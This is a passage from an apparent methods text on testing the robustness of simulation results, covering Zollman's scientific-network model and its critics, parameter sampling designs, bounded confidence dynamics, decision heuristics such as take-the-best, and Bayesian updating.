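The finding that metanorms usually fail within a million generations therefore depends on a rule that Axelrod's description did not specify. The 13% figure might also be higher in longer runs. If norms in the second rerun collapse at a constant rate and never recover, half the runs would have collapsed after about five million generations, five times the length simulated.

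## How much of the parameter range has been covered

More runs and longer runs make an estimate more reliable at the parameter values used, but they don't test other values. In the long run, the two-option learner chooses the better option 55.6% of the time when the success probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, but only 52.9% of the time when they are 0.1 and 0.2. The better option has a ten-point advantage in both cases, so a result from the first case can't be assumed to hold for every ten-point advantage.

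The earlier formula for the learner's long-run share shows where the rule holds. If B fails with probability $f$ and A with probability $f+0.1$, the share for B is

$$\frac{f+0.1}{2f+0.1},$$

which is at least 55% only if $f$ is 0.45 or less. The rule therefore needs A to succeed at least 45% of the time. Since A's success probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.9, the rule fails over half the range. Most simulated models have no such formula, and their authors have to decide which values to try.

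### Zollman's network of scientists

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, used simulation to argue that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. He begins with four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. They initially assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to the new treatment being better. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

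Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials come out slightly against it, each with a result that had probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance of two such results is 16%. If all four researchers hear both results, the most optimistic researcher's confidence that the new treatment is better falls from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody then uses the new treatment, so nobody will ever learn that it is better. If she had heard only her own result, her confidence would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake.

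The full model is a version of Bala and Goyal's. Action A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Action B succeeds with probability $0.5+d$, but the agents know only that the figure is either $0.5+d$ or $0.5-d$. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round it tries its preferred action $n$ times, sees its own results and its neighbours', and updates by Bayes's rule. If a batch of $n$ trials of B contains $k$ successes, the odds that B is better are multiplied by

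$$\left(\frac{0.5+d}{0.5-d}\right)^{2k-n}.$$

Trials of A don't change the agents' beliefs, because A's success rate is the same whether or not B is better. A run ends in failure when every agent chooses A, and in success when every agent is more than 99.99% sure that B is better.

Zollman compared three networks: a cycle, in which each agent sees two neighbours; a wheel, which is a cycle with one agent linked to everybody; and a complete graph, in which everybody sees everybody. Over 10,000 runs for each size, agents in the cycle found the better action most often and those in the complete graph least often. The complete graph was the fastest and the cycle the slowest.

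He then tested every possible network of up to six agents, again with 10,000 runs each. The proportion of possible links that a network contained predicted its reliability better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links were more reliable. Inequality in the number of links per agent did not predict reliability in this way, so the wheel's weakness seems to come from how many links it has and not from its central agent. Removing any one link would have disconnected four of the five most reliable six-agent networks. In well-connected networks, unlucky results reached all the agents at once. After disappointing results, about four times as many agents changed their action in the complete graph as in the most reliable network.

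The search of small networks was exhaustive, but the report gives much less detail about the other parameters. According to a footnote, the three networks keep the same order "for any setting of the parameters".

### Where the effect disappears

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that Zollman always set B's success probability at 0.501 and gave each agent 1,000 trials per round. The three researchers reran the model with success probabilities from 0.501 to 0.7, communities of 4 to 100 agents, and batches from a single trial to several thousand. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times. They defined the "Zollman effect" as the cycle's success rate minus the complete graph's.

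| Quantity varied | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B's success probability | 10 agents, 1,000 trials | Effect below 2 points at 0.51, and zero from 0.525 |
| Trials per round | 10 agents, B at 0.51 | Effect larger with fewer trials |
| Number of agents | B at 0.501, 1,000 trials | Effect strongest in small communities |

With 100 agents and B at 0.501, the complete graph succeeded in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle succeeded in 100% of runs, a gain of less than one percentage point, but took 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as long.

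The size of a typical batch explains most of this pattern. When B succeeds with probability 0.501, 1,000 trials produce on average two more successes than failures, but chance typically moves that difference by about 32, so some 46% of batches misleadingly count against B. At 0.525 the average difference is 50, and only about 5% of batches are misleading. An agent who sees ten such batches will hardly ever abandon B, so a sparse network has few misleading results to keep from spreading. Large communities also have an advantage that does not depend on communication. A community fails immediately if every agent starts out preferring A, which happens to one in 16 groups of four but only one in 1,024 groups of ten.

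Rosenstock and colleagues found the same pattern in a later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, whose agents usually take the action with the better record but occasionally experiment with the other. The worse action always yields 0, and the better one yields a random amount with mean 1 and standard deviation 9. Cycles do better than complete graphs when agents experiment 5% of the time, and worse when they experiment 35% of the time. Both differences shrank when Rosenstock and colleagues raised the mean to 4 or cut the standard deviation to 3.

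In simulations of the original model, the complete graph never beat the cycle. The footnote's claim about the ranking of the networks may therefore be true, with differences too small for the simulations to detect. But Zollman also concluded that a community of "more isolated individuals" is preferable when accuracy matters most, and this practical recommendation is not supported over much of the range tested, where isolation brings no noticeable gain in accuracy.

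### Why a small region may still matter

Rosenstock and colleagues say that most of the parameter space shows no effect, based on a chart in which each agent makes 1,000 trials per round and B's advantage runs from almost nothing to 20 points. The batch size matters because, when B's advantage $d$ is small, $d$ and the number of trials $n$ affect the agents' beliefs almost entirely through the product $nd^2$. (A batch of trials of B adds about $8nd^2$ to the log odds on average, with a variance of about $16nd^2$.) A one-point advantage with ten trials is therefore about as hard to detect as Zollman's tenth of a point with 1,000.

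By the same approximation, the results at 0.51 with 1,000 trials should roughly carry over to 0.6 with ten trials. The size of the region where the effect is two points or more depends on what the researcher holds fixed. When agents make 1,000 trials, this region covers less than a twentieth of the chart's range of advantages, but when they make ten, it could cover close to half.

We also can't infer from the region's size how often real communities fall inside it. A single researcher would need about two million trials of B for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, but only about 3,100 to detect a difference of 2.5 points. One good study can settle whether the larger difference exists, but the smaller one could keep a field divided for years, so lasting disputes may well be concentrated in the small part of the parameter range where Zollman found his effect.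 Rosenstock and colleagues mention an experiment by Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone (2008) in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better on harder searches.

The possibility result also still holds. Zollman claimed a benefit "in some circumstances", and his runs show that such circumstances exist in the model. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that he and others had used the model to make a stronger suggestion, that the effect might happen in real science and deserves further study. They call this a "how-potentially" claim. It is less persuasive if the effect needs special conditions and nobody knows whether real communities meet them.

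They also question whether a community with too little data should withhold data from its members. The members could instead test both actions for longer, or require more evidence before they abandon one. Either policy guards against an early mistake while letting everyone use all the results.

### Random sampling in place of a theorem

*Computational Economics and Economic Theory* (Judd, 1997) argues that a theory can be studied by means other than proving theorems. One of its proposals is to draw parameter values at random and check a claim at each draw. The earlier $3/n$ bound then applies to parameter settings instead of runs. If 299 independent draws all satisfy the claim, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that exceptions fill less than 1% of the parameter space, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05.

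The number of draws required does not depend on the number of parameters. It is 299 for a model with two parameters and for a model with fifty. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 draws.

However, 1% of the space means 1% of the distribution from which the researcher drew the values. Suppose someone claims that the two-option learner always succeeds on at least 5% of steps in the long run. This is false if both options succeed less than 5% of the time. The exceptions fill about 0.5% of the square containing all pairs of success probabilities, so 299 uniform draws have a 23% chance of missing them all. The researcher would then correctly conclude that exceptions fill less than 1% of the square.

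That conclusion is useless to someone choosing between two web adverts that one viewer in a hundred clicks on, because the learner's success rate is far below 5%. The researcher would have seen the problem by drawing the logarithm of each probability uniformly, with probabilities between 0.001 and 1, because about 40% of those draws are exceptions. Neither distribution is wrong in itself. The uniform one gives most of its weight to options that often succeed, while the logarithmic one gives as much weight to the range from 0.001 to 0.01 as to the range from 0.1 to 1.

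Judd's calculation also assumes that each draw gives a definite yes or no, but in Zollman's model a draw gives only an estimate of each network's success rate. Checking 299 settings with 10,000 runs for each of two networks takes about six million runs. Even then, the cycle will sometimes do worse by chance at settings where the networks are equally good. The researcher should therefore state the claim with a margin, for example that the cycle is never more than one point worse, and make enough runs to test it.

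Some researchers choose the test points by judgement instead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses an economic model too complex for more than trivial proofs. It states a claim, picks a finite set of parameter values with a focus on "intuitively likely regions", solves for the equilibria at each one, and accepts the claim if it holds every time. This concentrates the testing where the researchers expect real cases to be. But because they did not draw the points at random, no figure like 1% follows, and exceptions may lie in regions they did not think to test. The paper therefore calls its claims robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results.

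### Grids, random draws and space-filling samples

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski report Judd's view that simulations are easier to test for robustness than analytical models, since changing a parameter only requires entering a new number in the program. They add that the difficulty is an "embarrassment of riches". Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations. Changing one parameter at a time from a base setting covers only 55 of them and never tests two changes together.

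A random sample can be any size, and so can a Latin hypercube, the best-known space-filling design. With 100 points, a Latin hypercube divides each parameter's range into 100 equal slices and places the points so that each slice contains exactly one. The researcher combines the slices of different parameters at random.

The best design depends on the shape of the region where the claim fails. Here is how three samples of 100 points perform with two parameters:

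| Design | Exceptions fill a strip covering 2% of one parameter's range | Exceptions fill a square covering a tenth of each range |
|---|---|---|
| 10-by-10 grid, evenly spaced | Missed about 80% of the time | Always found |
| Independent random draws | Missed 13% of the time | Missed 37% of the time |
| Latin hypercube | Always found | Missed about a third of the time |

(The 80% assumes that the strip's position is random.)

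The grid has only ten values of each parameter, so a narrow strip of exceptions usually falls between two of them. The Latin hypercube has 100 values of each, but does little better than random draws when exceptions occur only at a particular combination of values. Its points are not independent, so the calculation with 299 draws does not strictly apply to it either. A researcher who wants good coverage and Judd's guarantee can explore the model with a space-filling sample, then test the claim with new independent draws.

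The scale on which parameter values are spaced matters as much as the design. In Zollman's model with ten agents and 1,000 trials, an evenly spaced grid of values for B from 0.5 to 0.7 in steps of 0.025 would have shown no effect, because the actions are equally good at 0.5 and the networks do equally well from 0.525 upwards. A grid with advantages of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and so on would have found the effect at its first point. The choice of scale also affects how to apply Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's view that a model is epistemically worthless if its results change with small variations in its parameters. A move from 0.501 to 0.525 is small in absolute terms, but it makes B's advantage 25 times as large.

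### Searching for counterexamples

None of these designs uses the results from earlier points to choose later ones. In 1998 the economist John Miller proposed "active nonlinear tests", in which a search algorithm looks for parameter values at which a model's result no longer holds. He demonstrated them on World3, a simulation of the world's population, economy and resources.

The researcher first needs a measure of how close the claim is to failing. The program then makes small changes to the parameters, keeps those that bring the claim closer to failure, and repeats this from several starting points. For the claim that the two-option learner succeeds on at least one step in twenty, the measure is its success rate. If the search starts with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, any reduction in either one lowers that rate, so the search moves directly toward values where the claim fails. Uniform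 random sampling would take about 200 draws on average to find such values.

The measure must vary enough to guide the search. Suppose someone who doubts that network structure ever matters starts a search with B at 0.6, ten agents and 1,000 trials. The Zollman effect is zero there and at every nearby setting, so it gives the search no direction. The average time to convergence would be a better guide, because Rosenstock and colleagues found that communities that took longer to converge tended to show a larger effect. A program that searched for slow convergence would therefore move towards settings where network structure matters.

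When the model includes randomness, a search also tends to pick out settings where chance exaggerated the result. The researcher should rerun any apparent counterexample with new seeds before rejecting the claim. A search that finds no counterexample gives no percentage comparable to Judd's, because the program did not draw its points independently and may have kept testing the same part of the space.

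Economists have begun to give some of this work to language models. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) sets out a protocol for developing economic theory with them, and compares a single pass by one model, an adversarial pair and a team of agents. It checks results with an adversarial search for counterexamples, Monte Carlo simulation and a ledger of what still has to be shown. It treats each answer from a model as a lead to check.

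### When finitely many points are enough

A finite set of tests can sometimes cover almost the whole range with certainty. Kubler (2007) showed in *Approximate Generalizations and Computational Experiments* that this is possible if the researcher can put an upper limit on how many separate pieces the set of favourable parameter values breaks into along any straight line.

For example, suppose there is one parameter, and a claim holds at 1,001 evenly spaced values from one end of its range to the other. Any exceptions must lie in the 1,000 gaps between these values. If the researcher can prove that the values where the claim holds form at most two separate intervals, only one gap can contain exceptions, because exceptions in two gaps would create at least three intervals. The exceptions therefore fill at most 0.1% of the range. Without a limit on the number of intervals, every gap could contain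 exceptions. Kubler gives assumptions under which economic models have such limits.

The parameter range of a model with thresholds can divide into many regions in which the model behaves differently. A well-known example is the bounded confidence model, which Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002. Each agent has an opinion between 0 and 1. At every step, all agents simultaneously move to the average of the opinions within a fixed distance of their own, including their own. This distance is the confidence level. Intuitively, raising it should make consensus easier.

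Eight agents are enough to show otherwise. Suppose five start at 0 and the others at 0.25, 0.52 and 1:

| Confidence level | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.48 | No consensus |
| From 0.48 to just below 0.52 | Consensus |
| From 0.52 to just below 0.53875 | Seven agents agree and one is left alone |
| From 0.53875 upwards | Consensus |

At a confidence level of 0.5, the agent at 0.52 listens to the agents at 0.25 and 1 but not to the five at 0. It moves to 0.59 and keeps the two sides linked long enough for them to converge. At a confidence level of 0.52, the same agent also listens to the five, who pull it down to about 0.22. The agent that began at 1 has by then moved only to 0.76, too far away to be influenced, so it stays there permanently. A grid of confidence levels in steps of 0.05 would miss this split and suggest a single threshold between 0.45 and 0.5.

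Hegselmann's *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023) returns to the model and emphasises that its transitions are wild as the confidence level rises, not smooth as the original analysis had suggested. A consensus reached at one level can break down at a higher one. Jan Lorenz had described this behaviour in 2006. Averages over many random starting positions can hide it, because consensus breaks down at different levels for different starts.

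Hegselmann's remedy was to find every confidence level at which the run changes for a given set of starting opinions. In the example, the smallest distance above 0.5 between any two opinions compared during a run at 0.5 is 0.52, so every level between 0.5 and 0.52 produces exactly the same run. Repeating the procedure from 0.52 gives 0.53875, then 0.65, 0.75 and 1. Together with 0.48, these are the only levels from 0.48 upwards at which the run changes, so six runs cover the infinitely many levels in that range.

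The method needs exact fractions, because rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can put a distance on the wrong side of the threshold. At a confidence level of 0.48, two of the eight agents are exactly 0.48 apart after the first step. If rounding makes that distance slightly too large, the program cuts the last link between the two sides and reports a permanent split, even though the model reaches consensus.

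## Choosing test problems and a measure of success for decision rules

To compare decision rules, researchers must choose test problems (the tasks or data sets on which the rules are tested) and a measure of success. Either choice can determine which rule performs best. In research on heuristics, for example, several comparisons between simple and elaborate rules gave surprising results that later work explained.

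### Gambles drawn at random

Thorngate (1980), in *Efficient Decision Heuristics*, had a computer generate random gambles and counted how often each of ten heuristics chose the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Each problem offered two, four or eight gambles with two, four or eight possible outcomes. Most of the heuristics, including some that ignored probabilities, regularly picked the best gamble and almost never picked the worst. Thorngate therefore suggested that people can often choose well without estimating probabilities accurately.

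Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, traced this result to how Thorngate had generated the probabilities. He drew a random number for each outcome and divided each number by their sum, which makes the probabilities within a gamble similar, especially when there are eight outcomes. A rule that treats all outcomes as equally likely then loses little. Johnson and Payne added a method that draws the first probability at random and each later one from the remaining probability, so one outcome is often much more likely than the others. They also tried removing dominated gambles, which are worse than another available gamble for anyone who prefers more money to less.

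They used 200 problems for each combination of settings. The table shows how often each rule chose the best gamble, averaged over the different numbers of gambles:

| Rule | Similar probabilities | Unequal probabilities | Similar, no dominated gambles | Unequal, no dominated gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the payoffs, ignoring probabilities | 75% | 61% | 43% | 38% |
| Compare only the likeliest outcomes | 63% | 74% | 54% | 67% |
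| Compare only the worst payoffs | 58% | 50% | 32% | 26% |
| Eliminate gambles with below-average payoffs | 50% | 46% | 31% | 30% |
| Choose at random | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The first two rules swap ranks when the probabilities are unequal. The next two do little better than chance once the dominated gambles are removed, so most of their apparent success came from avoiding those plainly bad options.

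Johnson and Payne also measured how much of the possible gain in expected value over a random choice each rule achieved, so a rule got partial credit for choosing a gamble nearly as good as the best. With eight gambles and similar probabilities, adding up payoffs identified the best gamble only 65% of the time but achieved 88% of the possible gain. To measure effort, they counted elementary steps such as reading or adding a number. Calculating expected values took 145 steps on average, adding up payoffs took 103 and elimination took 28. The way the gambles were drawn strongly affected accuracy but hardly affected effort.

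### Take-the-best and the German cities

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) instead used a real problem, judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They took the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people and nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. A cue's validity is how often the city with the feature is the larger one, counting only pairs in which one city has it and the other doesn't. For football teams, this is 87%.

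Their heuristic, take-the-best, works as follows:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, look up the cue with the highest validity.
3. If one city has the feature and you don't know the other to have it, stop and choose the first.
4. Otherwise, go to the next most valid cue. If no cues remain, guess.

If neither city is the national capital or has hosted an exposition, but only one has a top football team, take-the-best chooses that city. It ignores the remaining six cues, even if they all favour the other city.

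Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics to suggest rules that would do better. They then simulated people who knew different numbers of cities and cue values, with 500 people of each of 504 types, and gave every person all 3,403 pairs of cities. The average scores were:

| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% |
| Weighted tallying (add up the validities of the features a city has) | 65.8% |
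| Multiple regression (choose the weights that best fit the populations) | 65.7% |
| Tallying (count the features a city has) | 65.6% |
| Minimalist (take-the-best with cues in random order) | 64.7% |
| Weighted linear rule (also subtract for features it lacks) | 62.3% |
| Unit-weight linear rule (the same, with equal weights) | 62.1% |

Take-the-best looked up fewer than a third of the cue values on average, while the rules that combine cues used them all.

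The two linear rules came last because of how they handled unrecognised cities. Most German cities lack most of the features, so a recognised city lost many points, and the rules often chose an unrecognised city instead. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave the linear rules the recognition step from take-the-best, the whole difference disappeared. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the value of weighing several cues.

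The order of the questions also mattered. In an early version of the contest, the program compared the largest city with all the others, then the second largest, and so on. A heuristic called take-the-last, which starts with whichever cue settled the previous question, won by about ten percentage points because the same few cues kept pointing to the same large city. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein shuffled the pairs, its score fell to 64.5%.

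A further weakness is that regression chose its weights using the same cities on which it was tested. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein later compared rules on 20 data sets and measured separately how well each rule fitted known cases and how well it predicted new ones:

| Rule | Cues used, on average | Known cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Count cues for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
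| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression ranks first at fitting but third at predicting. It adjusts a weight for every cue, so it partly fits chance patterns in the sample that do not recur. Predictive accuracy, shown in the last column, is the more useful measure because people usually need to judge cases whose answers they don't know.

### Theorems that explain the scores

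These contests did not explain why ignoring most of the cues costs so little. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage found one condition under which it costs nothing. Suppose a linear rule gives cue $i$ the weight $w_i$, with the cues in order of decreasing weight, and each weight is larger than all the later ones together:

$$w_i > w_{i+1} + w_{i+2} + \dots + w_k.$$

If a linear rule gives four yes-or-no cues the weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, for example, the first cue that separates two objects gives one of them a lead that the remaining cues cannot reverse. A rule that stops at this cue will always agree with the linear rule.

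The condition is strict, and the German cities do not meet it when the validities are used as weights. The top three validities are 1.00, 0.91 and 0.87, so the second and third cues together can easily outweigh the first. Take-the-best and weighted tallying still had the same average score.

Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, explain such agreement with a condition on the options instead of the weights. One option simply dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue. It cumulatively dominates the other if it is at least as good on the first cue, on the total of the first two, on the total of the first three, and so on. For example, an option with cue values 1, 0, 1 cumulatively dominates one with 0, 1, 1, because its running totals are 1, 1, 2 and the other's are 0, 1, 2.

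With three cues, let $\Delta_i$ be the first option's advantage on cue $i$. The difference between the two options' linear scores is

$$w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2+w_3\Delta_3=(w_1-w_2)\Delta_1+(w_2-w_3)(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)+w_3(\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3).$$

If the weights never increase from one cue to the next, every bracket containing weights is at least zero. Cumulative dominance makes the other brackets at least zero too, so the dominant option scores at least as high whatever the exact weights. Take-the-best also chooses it, because the first cue on which the options differ must favour it.

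Cumulative dominance is much more common than simple dominance. Suppose there are two options and each has each feature with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that one option dominates the other, or that they are identical, is:

| Number of cues | Simple dominance | Cumulative dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 97% |
| 5 | 44% | 87% |
| 9 | 15% | 70% |

Real cues are not independent coin tosses, so in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek counted how often these conditions hold in 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, sport and ecology. With yes-or-no cues, one object cumulatively dominated or was equivalent to the other in an average of 87% of pairs. Only 17% of the fitted linear rules had weights that met Martignon and Hoffrage's condition. Cumulative dominance is therefore the better explanation for most of the agreement.

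Şimşek created most of the yes-or-no cues by splitting numbers at the median, which made the heuristic look better. With the original numbers, cumulative dominance held in only 58% of pairs. A rule that stops at the first cue that separates the options averaged 98% of the linear rule's accuracy with yes-or-no cues and 94% with numbers, falling to 51% in the worst numerical data set. The split also discarded information, since the linear rule's accuracy fell from 79% to 74%.

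Both theorems give conditions under which take-the-best agrees with a linear rule, but this agreement is useful only if the linear rule is accurate. In Şimşek's yes-or-no data sets, the linear rule's accuracy ranged from 55%, hardly better than guessing, to 86%.

### Which problems a result carries over to

The theorems suggest how to tell whether a result will hold elsewhere. Take-the-best should match a linear rule for choosing between job applicants, as it did for the German cities, if one applicant usually dominates the other cumulatively. Someone who knows the cues' order of importance can check this without knowing which applicants would turn out best. Even another data set about cities may give a different result if its cues are numerical and conflict with one another.

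The number of options is also part of a test problem's structure. *Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?* reports that one such heuristic performs worse at first as options are added, then improves and approaches perfection fairly quickly. In a very large set, some option probably has every desirable feature, and any sensible rule will find it. A test with two, four and eight options could therefore show a decline that reverses when more options are added.

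No rule can do better than the others on every conceivable problem. If we keep the cue values of the 83 German cities fixed and consider every possible ranking of their populations, then for any two cities, exactly half of the rankings put the first one ahead. A rule that chooses from the cue values therefore averages 50% correct over all the rankings, and so does a rule that always makes the opposite choice. Learning from other cities does not help, because whatever their ranking, half of the remaining possible rankings put the first of two unseen cities ahead.

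David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds where football teams are in large cities, worlds where they are in small ones, and worlds where city size makes no difference. People face only some of these worlds, so some rules can still work better than others in practice. But anyone who claims that one rule is better must specify the problems it is better for, or how those problems are weighted. The theorem does not apply to Thorngate's gambles, because their payoffs and probabilities determine which has the highest expected value. When success depends on other agents who adapt, the choice of opponents also matters.

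### Speed and accuracy in updating beliefs

One dispute about Bayesian updating centres on how to measure success. A Bayesian multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis makes the new evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The philosopher Igor Douven simulated agents who also add a bonus for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. When the agents had to learn the unknown bias of a coin, those using the bonus tended to become confident of the truth sooner than Bayesians did. Yet theorems, including one by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006), show that Bayesian updating maximizes expected accuracy.

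A small example shows how both can be right. A coin gives heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at first. The agent with the bonus rule adds 0.1 to whichever possibility better explains the latest toss, before rescaling. If the first tosses are all heads, the agents' confidence in the 60% coin rises as follows:

| Heads in a row | Bayesian | With bonus |
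|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 78.9% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 87.2% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 92.4% |

An agent that acts at 90% confidence can act after four heads in a row if it uses the bonus, while the Bayesian has to wait until heads lead tails by six. But only 83.5% of the coins that begin with four heads are 60% coins, so the agent with the bonus is overconfident and will be wrong about one time in six. Its beliefs are also less accurate on average. After one toss, the expected squared difference between its confidence and the truth (counted as 1 or 0) is 0.244, compared with 0.240 for the Bayesian.

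Douven measures how long an agent takes to reach a set level of confidence. The theorems are about the average accuracy of beliefs after given evidence, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. A result on one measure does not contradict a result on the other. Douven defends speed as a goal because people such as doctors may have to act before they can collect more evidence.

One objection is that a Bayesian can also decide quickly by acting at a lower level of confidence. In the example, a Bayesian who waits for 90% confidence needs 25.2 tosses on average and is right 91.9% of the time. One who acts when either side leads by four needs 13.4 tosses on average, and both its confidence and its accuracy are 83.5%. Comparing the two updating rules at the same threshold therefore mixes up how an agent forms beliefs with how confident it must be before it acts. A fairer test would set a penalty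 for each toss and each mistake, let each agent use its best threshold, and compare the total penalties. If the Bayesian's assumptions about the coins are correct, no other rule can have a lower expected penalty.

The theorems are also limited, because real agents' assumptions are often wrong. Suppose the coins give heads 70% or 30% of the time, but both agents assume 60% and 40%. After one head, the correct confidence is 70%, and the agent with the bonus is closer to it than the Bayesian is. The expected squared error is 0.211 for the agent with the bonus and 0.220 for the Bayesian. A simulation can show how often a bonus helps, but the answer depends on which mistaken assumptions the researcher includes.

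Bas van Fraassen raised a different objection to bonuses. A bookmaker who knows the agent's rule can offer it a series of bets that each look fair, but the agent will lose money overall however the coin lands. On this objection, coherence, or consistency among an agent's beliefs and choices, matters as well as speed and accuracy.

### A design for an untested conjecture

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that accuracy and coherence can conflict. One of his examples is take-the-n-best, a more cautious version of take-the-best. It goes through the cues in the same order and keeps a tally, adding 1 for each cue that favours the first city and subtracting 1 for each that favours the second. It stops when the tally reaches $n$ or $-n$, or when the cues run out, and chooses the city that is ahead. If there is a tie, it makes no judgment. With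 $n=1$ and no ties, it is the same as take-the-best for cities the agent recognises.

Thorstad expects even a moderate increase in $n$ to improve accuracy, because one unusual cue can no longer decide the judgment by itself. He also shows that the rule can produce cycles, judging A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. Take-the-best never does this when it uses a fixed order of cues. He leaves a full study of the rule's accuracy to others.

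His main argument for greater accuracy is that the rule becomes tallying when $n$ is large, and tallying often does about as well as regression. The contests above give this argument little support. Tallying scored slightly below take-the-best on the German cities, and counting cues for and against scored two points below take-the-best on new cases in the 20 data sets. Any improvement would have to come from intermediate values of $n$ or from other kinds of problem.

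Some algebra before the simulation helps to choose the test problems. Thorstad's example of a circle uses five cues with values of 0, 1 or 2. With yes-or-no cues and $n=2$, a circle needs at least six:

| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

City C leads A by two after the second cue, so the rule stops and chooses C. The other two comparisons never reach a lead of two, so the final tallies decide them. A beats B by one, and B beats C by one. Fewer cues would not be enough. When C gets two ahead of A, B must be one ahead of A and one behind C, or another comparison would have stopped too. A then has to gain two cues on B, and B has to gain two on C. No cue can do both, because B would have to have the feature and lack it. The same argument gives a minimum of $2n+2$ cues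 for any required lead $n$ above 1.

A study that used five yes-or-no cues would therefore find no circles and might wrongly report that the extra caution has no drawback. The nine German cues allow circles only for $n=2$ and $n=3$. When $n$ is as large as the number of cues, the rule compares totals, and circles are again impossible.

Cumulative dominance limits how much accuracy can change. If one city cumulatively dominates the other, the dominated city never has the higher tally, so take-the-n-best makes the same choice as take-the-best or ends in a tie. If dominance is as common as in Şimşek's yes-or-no data, the two rules can make opposite choices in only about 13% of pairs on average.

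The study should use real data sets with at least six cues, in both numerical and yes-or-no form, to find out how often the conjecture holds. It should also use artificial problems, in which the researcher controls the number of cues, their weights and the correlations between them, to find out why. In each data set, the program should learn the order of the cues from half the objects and test every rule on pairs from the other half, using the same random splits for all the rules. The comparison should include take-the-best, tallying, regression and the minimalist rule, which is a useful control because its random cue order can produce circles without any gain in accuracy.

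Accuracy is the share of test pairs that a rule gets right, with half a point for each tie. Incoherence is the share of groups of three objects in which the judgments form a circle. An agent who tosses a coin for every pair would produce circles in 25% of groups. Ties should count as missing judgments when measuring incoherence, since breaking them at random would create circles that the rule itself did not produce. At least one of the three judgments in a circle must be wrong, so if 6% of groups contain circles, at least 2% of pairs have wrong answers. The program should also record how many cues each rule looks up, since a larger $n$ requires more effort.

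Some philosophers would reject this measure of incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a circle produced by an algorithm over time does not show that anyone held inconsistent preferences at a single moment, because people can change their minds. The simulation can avoid this objection if the agent stores all its judgments and gets no new information between comparisons. As Thorstad points out, an agent who also believes that "larger than" is transitive then holds contradictory beliefs.

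The researcher should decide beforehand how large a gain in accuracy would matter, such as one percentage point, and treat each data set as one observation, because pairs that share a city are not independent. If the gain varies between data sets with a standard deviation of three points, about 70 data sets would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of one point. The possible results have different implications for the conjecture:

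| Accuracy with $n=2$ or $3$, compared with take-the-best | Circles | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| At least one point higher | Clearly more common | Supports the conjecture |
| At least one point higher | Absent or negligible | Accuracy improves without a loss of coherence |
| Gain of one point ruled out | Clearly more common | Coherence is lost for no useful gain |

The last two rows would count against the conjecture for the kinds of problem tested. If the confidence interval includes both zero and one point, the study needs more data sets.

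Even a result in the first row would not show whether an agent could repair its judgments afterwards. Thorstad describes theorems showing that, under common measures of accuracy, an incoherent set of probabilities always becomes more accurate if it moves towards the nearest coherent set. The study could test a similar repair for judgments of size by ranking the cities by how many comparisons each one wins. If the repaired ranking is as accurate as the original judgments, the agent can have both accuracy and coherence, but it must make many more comparisons.

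## Choosing opponents for strategies in repeated games

Researchers can test a rule for comparing cities on a fixed list of cities. A rule for playing a game has no such list, because its score depends on the other players' rules. The standard case is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet round after round. In each round a player usually earns:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
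|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

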